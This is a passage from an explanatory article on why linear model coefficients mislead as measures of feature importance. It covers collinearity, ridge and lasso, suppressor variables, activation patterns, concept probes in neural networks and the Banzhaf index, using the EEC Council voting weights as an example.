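With 200 cases per feature, the coefficients were much more stable. The models also predicted well, explaining about 74% of the variance in both the training data and new data, which rules out overfitting. But the average coefficients had hardly changed, and they still made little physical sense. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their coefficients had opposite signs. The glass data showed the same pattern for quantities averaged over neighbouring distances.

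The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest coefficients in the superconductor model. Its variance inflation factor was about 10,000, which means the other 80 features predict 99.99% of its variance. By a common rule of thumb, a factor above 10 indicates severe collinearity. The factors in the glass data were even larger.

To explain the opposite signs, Sharma and colleagues break the correlation matrix into its *eigenvectors*, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features. Each has an eigenvalue equal to the combination's variance. For the two tumour measurements, the combinations are the sum, with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and the difference, with one of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Least squares divides each combination's association with the label by its eigenvalue:

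sum: ½ × (0.50 + 0.45) / 1.95 = 0.24

difference: ½ × (0.50 − 0.45) / 0.05 = 0.50

The coefficient for length is 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.74, and the coefficient for width is 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.26. Dividing by 0.05 turns a small gap between two correlations into coefficients with opposite signs. When there are many features, the smallest eigenvalues tend to belong to combinations that subtract nearly identical features from each other, so the signs alternate. The smallest eigenvalue was about 0.00005 in the superconductor data and 0.00000000000002 in the glass data.

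Small eigenvalues also explain why accuracy doesn't reveal distorted coefficients. Lowering the coefficient for length by 0.3 and raising the one for width by 0.3 makes both positive (0.44 and 0.04), but the share of the label's variance that the model explains falls only from 25.6% to 24.7%. Raising both by 0.3 would make the predictions worse than always predicting the average.

Some datasets give more stable signs. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) refits linear models to three educational datasets on 100 random splits and reports the ten largest standardised coefficients for each. In one dataset no sign changed, and in the other two the least stable coefficients changed sign in 4% and 2% of splits. This is a fairly easy test, because random samples of 80% of the same data overlap heavily and large coefficients are the least likely to change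 sign. Stable coefficients can also be hard to interpret. Two features in one dataset have coefficients of 0.270 and −0.270 with identical standard deviations. They are probably two columns coding the same yes/no answer, in which case each coefficient shows only half the effect.

### Ridge, lasso and sign constraints

Ridge regression adds a constant α to every eigenvalue before dividing. With standardised features, α is the ridge penalty λ divided by the number of cases. If α is 0.1, the eigenvalue for the sum rises from 1.95 to 2.05, which hardly affects the sum's influence, but the eigenvalue for the difference rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which greatly reduces the difference's influence. For the tumours, the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.07. The table uses the ridge version of the inflation factor that Sharma and colleagues use, and its last column gives the correlation between the score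 and the label.

| α | Length | Width | Inflation factor | Correlation with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 10.3 | 0.506 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | −0.17 | 7.2 | 0.506 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 2.7 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.3 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.485 |

Ridge had a similar effect on the physics data. With α at 0.1, the coefficients varied much less between samples and most of the alternating signs disappeared. Sharma and colleagues also prove that the inflation factor cannot exceed 1 / (4α), so an α of 0.025 is enough to keep it at or below 10 in any dataset with standardised features. In the wage model, the penalty that scikit-learn chose by cross-validation made the age and experience coefficients both positive, and the predictions were about as good as before.

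Sharma and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading ridge coefficients as feature importance, and the table shows why. The coefficient for width ranges from −0.26 to 0.14 while the quality of the score barely changes, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one row to another. Analysts usually choose α for predictive performance, which has no particular connection with interpretability. The sensible signs are also less reassuring than they look, because as α grows, the coefficients become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the label. A strong enough penalty therefore gives every feature the sign of its correlation, which one can calculate without fitting a model.

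The lasso keeps one of several near-copies and drops the rest. For the tumours, a moderate lasso penalty keeps length and sets the coefficient for width to exactly zero. In a sample where width was more correlated with the label, it would keep width instead. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) list ten earlier papers that noted this behaviour without proving it, and give what they believe is the first proof. Their proof covers the case where an important variable is hidden but the analyst has two equally good measurements of it. As the sample grows and the measurements become more precise, the lasso tends to pick either one with equal probability and to leave out the other until the penalty is much weaker.

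A zero coefficient therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. In a body-fat dataset that Hu and Yang examine, weight has a correlation of 0.62 with body fat. The lasso and two similar methods still rarely select it, because other measurements, such as hip size (correlation with weight 0.93), carry much the same information. The selected features also changed when only the random split used for cross-validation changed. Hu and Yang cite another study in which removing 5% of the cases changed the lasso's selection by more than 15 features on average.

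One way to stabilise the lasso's choice of features is to refit it on many subsamples and keep the features it selects most often, but the selections are then divided among near-copies. With ten equally good measurements of the hidden variable, each is selected about a tenth of the time and may rank below a weaker feature that has no copies. Faletto and Bien therefore count how often the lasso selects any member of a group of correlated features. This gives a stable result for the group but does not identify which member matters. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) and *A Stable Lasso* (2025) propose other ways to stabilise the choice.

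Sharma and colleagues conclude that physicists should select a few relevant features, possibly with the lasso. Because the lasso is unstable, the choice between nearly identical features should come from knowledge of the subject. Huber and colleagues make a similar point about penalties in general, which may suppress a feature that is a cause and keep one that is its effect.

Another remedy is to set the signs in advance. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, observe that correlation often produces coefficients whose signs experts reject, and they describe training methods that force the signs to match the experts' views. Doctors may be more willing to use such a model, but its signs are no longer evidence that the experts are right.

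### Different classifiers with the same accuracy

Leo Breiman asked which explanation to believe when several models fit equally well but explain the data differently. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often this problem affects the predictions of linear classifiers. One of their datasets has 5,380 records, each with 18 yes/no features, from COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. They searched for the linear classifier that made the fewest errors in predicting rearrest, and then for others that were almost as accurate. The table gives some coefficients from three classifiers.

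| Feature | Best classifier | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under | 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Aged 46 or over | −16.4 | −9.9 | −7.8 |
| Female | −16.3 | −9.7 | −7.6 |
| Two or more prior offences | 16.4 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| Five or more prior offences | 16.6 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| Error on training data | 32.7% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Error on test data | 33.4% | 33.4% | 34.5% |

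The best classifier and the first rival have the same error rates, and their predictions differ for fewer than 1% of people. Yet in one, being 25 or under counts about a thirtieth as much as being female, while in the other it counts slightly more than being female. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either set of coefficients as an account of the factors behind reoffending.

The second rival is about one percentage point less accurate than the best classifier and gives a different prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one linear classifier within one point of the best in accuracy gives a different prediction. Across the eight datasets that Marx and colleagues studied, this figure ranged from 4% to 53%.

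These figures come from an exhaustive search, and ordinary training methods find less disagreement. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, the 17% fell to 7% and the 44% to 10%. A classifier whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best can disagree with it on at most twice the best classifier's error rate, plus one point, so highly accurate classifiers must make nearly the same decisions. Their coefficients can still differ, because weight can be divided among nearly identical inputs in many ways. Their probabilities can differ too. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two classifiers that make the same yes/no predictions but put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%.

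### Asthma and pneumonia

Even a stable coefficient can be misleading about causes. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes how a rule-based model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Logistic regression did too, and gave asthma a negative weight.

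Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the model to send them home would take away the care that had protected them. A larger sample would only have made the estimate of the misleading weight more precise.

Whether the weight is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a lecture on a later model that had learned the same pattern, Caruana (2022) says it is correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. The scikit-learn documentation includes a similar warning about the wage model. Able people may both stay in school longer and earn more, in which case the coefficient for education overstates how much an extra year of school would raise someone's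 pay.

The pneumonia case is also one of the best arguments for readable models. On one dataset, a neural network ranked patients by risk much better than logistic regression did (0.86 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers still chose logistic regression because they could correct its asthma weight by setting it to zero or making it positive, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the network had learned. Their caution seems justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that draws a separate curve for each feature, and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, the old network had probably learned such patterns too, but nobody knew because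 the rule-based model had not learned them.

The negative weight on asthma stood out because the model was readable and doctors know that asthma is dangerous for somebody with pneumonia. If treatment had distorted the weight but left it with the expected sign, the distortion would probably have gone unnoticed.

Correlation between features also makes a faulty weight harder to fix. Changing the asthma weight by hand does not change the weight on chronic lung disease, which may have the same fault. Removing asthma and retraining may be no better, because features correlated with asthma can take over part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features changes the terms for the other features.

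## Why a feature unrelated to the class can get a large weight

The misleading coefficients in the previous section belonged to features that were at least related to the class. Width had a negative coefficient, but wider tumours were more often cancerous. A feature can also get a large coefficient when it has no relation to the class. Suppose that one feature contains a signal that separates the classes, mixed with noise, and that another feature contains only the noise:

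x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose the feature x₁ is the sum of a signal and noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The signal is 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and the noise doesn't depend on the class. Since x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, a classifier with the coefficients 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0 is always correct. The two coefficients are equally large, but x₂ alone predicts the class no better than guessing. Features like x₂, which are unrelated to the class but improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature, are called *suppressor variables*. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives this example for brain recordings, where one sensor might pick up brain activity and the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat.

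Linear discriminant analysis arrives at these coefficients through its formula, Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so m₁ − m₀ is (2, 0). If the coefficients were just this difference, x₂ would get zero. Its weight comes from Σ⁻¹, which corrects for how the features vary together within each class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work this out for noise with a standard deviation of s₁ in x₁ and s₂ in x₂ and a correlation of c between the two. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Because the second entry of (2, 0) is zero, only the first column of Σ⁻¹ matters, and that column is proportional to (s₂², −c s₁s₂). Dividing by s₂² gives:

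coefficients ∝ (1, −c × s₁ / s₂)

When the correlation c is 0, x₂ gets no weight. If the two features have equal standard deviations, the coefficients approach (1, −1) as c approaches 1. At c = 1, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, but subtracting x₂ from x₁ still separates the classes.

The suppressor can even get the larger coefficient. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and zero on x₂, and the noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first column of Σ⁻¹ is then proportional to (0.15, 0.30), so x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁. If the classes are equally common, adding x₂ reduces the lowest possible error rate from 6.9% to 1.0%.

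Part of that factor of two comes from the units, because x₂ varies much less than x₁. The standardised coefficients are 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂. With one informative feature and one suppressor, the suppressor's standardised coefficient is always smaller, though it is nearly as large when the noise is much stronger than the signal. But if two features contained the same signal and the same noise, they would share the weight, and the suppressor could rank first even after standardising.

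### Blood pressure and age

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure rises with age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 10 at any age.

| Person | Blood pressure | Half their age | Score (difference) |
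|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 30 | 115 | 15 | 100 |
| Ill, aged 30 | 125 | 15 | 110 |
| Healthy, aged 70 | 135 | 35 | 100 |
| Ill, aged 70 | 145 | 35 | 110 |

No threshold on blood pressure alone can separate these four people, because the healthy 70-year-old has a higher pressure than the ill 30-year-old. The score "blood pressure − 0.5 × age" with a threshold of 105 separates them. The disease is equally common at every age, but age gets a coefficient of −0.5, which a reader might take to mean that older people are less likely to have it.

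Standardising the features doesn't help much here. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and half the people are ill, the standardised coefficients are 11.2 for blood pressure and −10 for age. More data wouldn't help either, because −0.5 is the correct unstandardised coefficient for age. In this respect, suppression differs from the instability that collinearity causes.

Conversely, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may see that age has a large coefficient and mistakenly reject a model that works perfectly.

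### Filters and patterns

In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A classifier is a backward model, which estimates the signal from the measurements. Its coefficients form a *filter* that extracts the signal, so they must also give weight to whatever helps remove the noise. A forward model describes each feature as a multiple of the signal plus noise. Those multiples form the *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each feature and with what sign. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals uses the filter, but a surgeon who wants to locate a brain function needs the pattern.

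For a linear classifier, one can convert the filter into a pattern:

pattern entry for feature i = covariance of xᵢ with the score / variance of the score

In matrix notation, the pattern is Σₓw / (wᵀΣₓw), where w holds the coefficients and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over all cases from both classes together. In the opening example, the score equals the signal. The covariance of x₁ with the signal is the signal's variance, and the covariance of x₂ with it is zero, so the filter (1, −1) becomes the pattern (1, 0). The filter (1, 2) from the other example also becomes (1, 0), and blood pressure and age get 1 and 0.

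The conversion assumes that each feature is a multiple of the score plus noise that is uncorrelated with the score. It also requires a sample from the population of interest, since covariances can differ between populations. Most importantly, the pattern describes how the features vary with the score, which matches how they vary with the signal only if the classifier has recovered the signal well.

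In the blood pressure example, if a model subtracts b points per year of age, the pattern entry for age is proportional to 0.5 − b. The entry is zero when the model corrects fully for age (b = 0.5), even though the coefficient for age is not zero. A model that ignores age (b = 0) has a pattern entry of 1.6 for age, because people with higher scores are then older on average. A penalty that shrinks the coefficient for age would leave the model between these two cases, and the pattern would wrongly suggest that age is related to the disease.

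Patterns still depend on the features' units. Each entry is in units of the feature per point of score, so recording a tumour's size in mm² instead of cm² multiplies its entry by 100. Dividing each entry by the feature's standard deviation solves this, but then noise in a feature lowers its rank.

For linear discriminant analysis without a penalty, the pattern is always proportional to m₁ − m₀, the difference between the class averages. Anyone can calculate that difference without training a classifier. Computing the pattern undoes the multiplication by Σ⁻¹ that produced the weights, so it is unclear how well the pattern still explains the classifier.

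Brain researchers currently use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity but keeps only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on the penalty, correlations between sources and how one labels the classes.

### Tests on data with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated data with known suppressors for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, because nobody knows for certain which features in real data are suppressors. At each of five signal strengths, they made 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class determined the brightness of two blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class changed the brightness of the upper left and upper right corners, and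 correlated noise affected every pixel. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to reduce the distractor's effect on the upper left.

The researchers trained logistic regression on 800 images from each dataset and applied more than a dozen explanation methods to the trained model. They measured how often each method ranked a pixel with class information above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal, the classifier was almost always right, but LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, scored only about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. Some methods, including permutation importance,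 gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor.

The test favoured activation patterns. The data came from the kind of forward model that Haufe and colleagues assume, and a pixel counted as important if its entry in the true pattern, which the method estimates, was not zero. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the other methods than for activation patterns. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

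In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues explain some of these failures by deriving each method's output for the two-feature example. LIME samples points around a case, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. When the original model is itself linear, the fitted coefficients are approximately proportional to its own, as Garreau and von Luxburg proved in 2020. LIME then effectively returns the coefficients that needed explaining, including the one for the suppressor. Using LIME on a neural network doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to interpret the coefficients of a linear model.

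Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision, have the same weakness. In the blood pressure example, the smallest change for an ill person with a score of 110 is a blood pressure 4 points lower and an age 2 years higher, which brings the score down to the threshold of 105. Getting older would not cure the illness, so someone who took this change as medical advice would be misled.

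People often check an explanation by removing a highly ranked feature and seeing whether the model gets worse. A suppressor passes this check. In the example with coefficients of 1 and 2, setting the suppressor's coefficient to zero raises the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%. The check therefore cannot distinguish a feature that contains information about the class from one that only removes noise.

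### Faithful to the model or to the data

These methods fail only by the standard that a feature must be statistically related to the class to count as important. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property in their 2026 paper. A defender of coefficients can reply that the classifier does subtract half a point for each year of age, so an account of it that left out age would be false. Each side is right about a different one of the four questions in the first section.

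A coefficient correctly describes how the output changes when only that feature changes. Entering an age one year higher on the form lowers the score by 0.5. But when a healthy person ages ten years, their blood pressure also rises by 5 points, and the score stays the same.

The coefficients also help explain individual decisions. Suppose the average person is 50 and has a blood pressure of 130, which gives a score of 105. Compared with that person, the healthy 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 135 gains 5 points from blood pressure and loses 10 from age. Age is the reason this patient gets a negative result, so an explanation of the decision has to mention it. The activation pattern cannot explain individual decisions because it is the same for every patient.

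If the classifier has recovered the signal, the pattern describes how a feature and the class go together better than the coefficient does. But the coefficient for age still describes something real. Among people with a blood pressure of 135, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, because that pressure is normal at age 70 but high at age 50.

Age greatly improves the model's accuracy even though it is not a sign of the disease. Which feature matters most therefore depends on whether we mean its contribution to accuracy or its relation to the disease.

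This matters when checking a model for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model may be using the attribute as evidence about how well somebody will work, or it may be removing the attribute's influence on another feature, which makes the score less dependent on the attribute. A regulator who looked only for nonzero coefficients would object in both cases, but would approve a model that ignored the attribute and relied on a feature the attribute had distorted.

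Haufe and colleagues conclude that developers of explanation methods work in the wrong order. In their account, LIME's creators never defined which features it should highlight, so a feature counted as important if LIME highlighted it. They want developers to first find out what users need to know and state that as a formal problem, then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data where the right answer is known. A regulator worried about discrimination, a doctor worried about spurious features and a programmer who wants to delete unused inputs need different answers, and no current method provides all three. Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to models that people call interpretable by design, including linear ones, because the same coefficients have different meanings depending on how the features are correlated.

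The statistical association property is a sensible requirement for scientific claims about diseases or brain regions, but a poor one for the questions about the output and about single cases, because the right answer to those may include a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues present the property as necessary for certain purposes, not as a full definition of a correct explanation.

### Patterns for nonlinear models

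A nonlinear model has no single set of coefficients to convert. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) therefore starts from the local linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around a case. Its method, PatternLocal, calculates each feature's covariance with the local model's score, giving more weight to training cases near the one being explained. It uses the score rather than the true class because covariance with the true class would explain the task, not the model.

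Their small example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, which vary independently around zero:

x₁ = s₁ + noise

x₂ = s₂ − noise

x₃ = noise

A case is in the positive class if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best score is (x₁ − x₃) × (x₂ + x₃), which removes the noise and multiplies the signals. For a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the local coefficients are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. If the noise has variance v, the covariances of x₃ with the three features are v, −v and v. The covariance of x₃ with the local score is then proportional to v − 2v + v = 0, so PatternLocal gives x₃ no importance.

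This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the cases scatter about equally in all directions, so the pattern reduces to the local coefficients. To work locally, the method needs a neighbourhood that is large enough to show the correlations and contains enough training cases.

The example is also a problem for the statistical association property. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is related to the class either, because someone who knows only x₁ still has even odds of guessing the class. Under a strict reading, no method could mark any of the three features as important, although together they determine the class completely. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems will need other definitions.

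Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images of Tetris shapes on a noisy background. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) explain in *EXACT* how suppressors arise in such images. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape contains some of the noise inside it, and a network can use that pixel to remove noise from the pixels inside. PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when a single shape could appear anywhere in any rotation. But in the rotation task with a smoothed background, two simple edge detectors did as well or better.

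An edge detector does not use the classifier, so a method can score well on this test without explaining any model. The researchers also tuned every method's settings by comparing its output with the correct answer on a separate set of images. This made the comparison fair, but a user with real data has no correct answer to tune the method with.

### Probes and concept vectors

Suppressors also affect research on the inside of neural networks. At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the *activations*. To find out whether the activations contain a concept, such as a sticking plaster in a photograph or the truth of a sentence, researchers collect inputs with and without the concept and train a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on the activations. If they treat the probe's coefficients as the concept's direction in activation space, those coefficients are a *concept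 activation vector*. Researchers use these vectors to detect concepts, test whether a network's output depends on a concept, and steer a network by adding the vector to its activations.

A probe's coefficients are faithful to the probe, but this is little help to researchers who want to know about the network. Even a very accurate probe may rely on something the network never uses. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, raises this concern and tests directions by steering the models with them.

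In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show that a probe's coefficient vector can turn away from the concept. In one simulation, they multiplied the dimension that contained the concept by 1,000. The coefficient for that dimension shrank in proportion, as it does under any change of units, so the vector turned away from the concept even though the concept had become easier to see. In another simulation, they added noise at an angle to the concept, and the vector turned to cancel the noise. They instead use a pattern, which is the covariance of each activation with the concept label. For a yes/no concept, this is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, so it doesn't require training a classifier.

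To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images, for instance by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They computed the true direction from the change in activations between the images with and without the concept. The pattern was closer to this direction than the coefficients of a support vector machine were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets. The coefficients were better at detecting whether the concept was present, which training had optimised them to do.

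The timestamps appeared only on melanomas, so the networks had learned to use them as a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks to ignore the timestamp's direction, using either a pattern or the coefficients from one of four kinds of linear classifier. The table shows the share of each network's decision that a separate explanation method assigned to the timestamp.

| Network | Before retraining | With coefficients | With pattern |
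|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 62% | 54–60% | 26% |
| ResNet18 | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 55% | 52% |

By this measure, the pattern made a large difference in only one of the three networks. It did raise ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73% when every test image had a timestamp, compared with at most 60% for the coefficients. But the network's accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%, a bigger loss than any of the coefficients caused.

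*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) finds the same gap between coefficients and patterns in language models. It examines 150 probes, covering 25 tasks at three layers in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It compares directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
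|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of averages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Coefficients and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar two of five training runs, coefficients | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar two of five training runs, pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The coefficients are related to the pattern, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine very near zero. But a researcher who took them for the direction in which the two groups of activations differ would be far off. The agreement between the pattern and the difference of averages is less informative, because for linear discriminant analysis the two are proportional by definition. The stability figures, which matter more in practice, show that the coefficients depend partly on which questions were used to train the probe, while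 the pattern hardly does.

The difference of averages is a common choice for steering language models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that it is the vector used in contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, and the direction other researchers have linked to a model's refusals. The paper compares a family of directions, using each as both a probe and a steering vector. The formula for these directions mixes the covariance within the classes with a covariance that is equal in all directions, much as ridge regression does. Without the equal covariance, the formula gives the coefficients of discriminant analysis. As the equal covariance dominates, the formula gives the difference of averages. A strongly penalised probe may therefore already be close to a pattern.

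Steering with ordinary coefficients can also work. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds probe coefficients to a model's activations or subtracts them, and in several examples the model's description of a scene changes as intended. This can happen because the cosine between a probe's coefficients and its pattern is always positive, so a strong enough push along the coefficients also moves the activations along the pattern. But with a cosine of 0.30, each unit of push moves them only 0.30 units along the pattern and 0.95 units at right angles to it, which may change other things. For detection, the coefficients can be the better choice, because a logistic regression probe may separate the classes better than the line between their averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

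A difference of averages has its own weakness because it contains everything that differs between the two groups. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties often occur together because both are more common in men. The vectors for such concepts point in similar directions, so adding "necktie" to an image may also add a moustache. Erogullari and colleagues reduced this overlap by training all the vectors together with a penalty on any pair not at right angles. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and detected their concepts nearly as well as before. If the penalty is too strong, however, the vectors may no longer point towards their concepts.

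## How the threshold determines which features matter

Units, correlations and suppressors all affect what a coefficient reveals about the score. A classifier then compares the score with a threshold, and this step can change which features matter even when the coefficients are simple and the features are independent. Consider three yes/no features, A, B and C:

score = 3A + 2B + 2C

The eight possible cases have scores of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7. Five thresholds give five different rules:

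| Threshold | A case is positive if it has | A decides | B decides | C decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any one feature | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2.5 | A alone, or B and C together | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3.5 | any two features | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 4.5 | A and at least one other | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5.5 | all three features | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The last three columns show, for each feature, in how many of the four combinations of the other two features changing it changes the decision. With a threshold of 3.5, changing any one feature changes the decision when exactly one of the other two is present, so all three have equal influence, although A's coefficient is 50% larger. With a threshold of 2.5 or 4.5, changing A changes the decision in three times as many combinations as changing B. The ratio of influence never matches the 1.5 ratio of the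 coefficients, whatever the threshold.

A can have the same count at two thresholds but play a different role. At a threshold of 2.5, A is enough for a positive decision but not necessary, while at 4.5 it is necessary but not enough. A doctor who knows only that symptom A has a coefficient of 3 cannot tell whether A alone is enough for a diagnosis or whether no one is diagnosed without it.

Very different coefficients can also give the same decisions. Coefficients of 100, 99 and 2 with a threshold of 100.5 give the rule "any two features" again, so C has as much influence as A even though its coefficient is a fiftieth the size. Standardising doesn't help if the three yes/no features are equally common, because they then have the same standard deviation and the ratios between the coefficients stay the same.

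The threshold matters for numeric features too. With the tumour rule's threshold of 10, a patient can be positive without any points from shape. If the threshold were 45, every positive decision would require points from shape, even though shape has the smallest effect on the score. Size and growth together add at most 45 points over the illustrative ranges, and the score has to exceed the threshold.

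### Luxembourg's vote

Political scientists know this problem from weighted voting, which works like a linear classifier. Each member's yes or no vote is a feature, the number of votes the member holds is that feature's coefficient, and the number of votes needed to pass a proposal sets the threshold. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave four votes each to France, Germany and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

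Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, though *Voting in the European Union* remarks that the country might have seemed over-represented, because it had a quarter of Germany's votes with a population two hundred times smaller. Kurz (2012) gives a short proof in *On the inverse power index problem*. The other five countries each have an even number of votes, so their total in favour is always even. If it reaches 12, the proposal passes without Luxembourg. Otherwise it is at most 10, and Luxembourg can raise it only to 11, which is too few.

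*Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) rewrites the rule without weights. A proposal passes if all three large countries support it, or if two of them do so together with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg does not appear in this version because its vote never affects the result, though this is not obvious from a quick look at the votes. The votes were six small numbers in a public treaty, but according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Brams and Affuso probably gave the first academic demonstration of this in 1976, when the rule was no longer in force.

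The textbook story needs correcting because, according to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), the 12-vote rule applied on its own only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. The three large countries had 12 votes together, but in those cases they still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

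Kurz compares the 12-vote rule with two variants, one with a quota of 11 and one in which the Netherlands has three votes. The table shows in how many of the 32 combinations of the other countries' votes each country would decide the outcome.

| Country | Actual rule | Quota of 11 | Three votes for the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 9 |
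| Belgium | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Lowering the quota by one vote gives Luxembourg as much influence as Belgium, which has twice as many votes. Giving the Netherlands one more vote halves Belgium's influence, even though Belgium's votes and the quota stay the same. Influence on the decision therefore depends on the threshold and all the coefficients together.

### The Banzhaf index

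Dividing these counts by the number of combinations gives the *Banzhaf index*. For a classifier with n yes/no features:

Banzhaf index of a feature = combinations of the other features in which it decides / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Under the actual rule, the index is 10/32 for France, 6/32 for Belgium and 0 for Luxembourg. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover trace the idea to a 1946 paper by L. S. Penrose, who began with how often a voter is on the winning side. If all 64 combinations of votes are equally likely, France wins in 42 of them and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg has no influence, so its 32 wins must be luck. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the share of wins and subtracting 1, which gives France 20/64, or 10/32.

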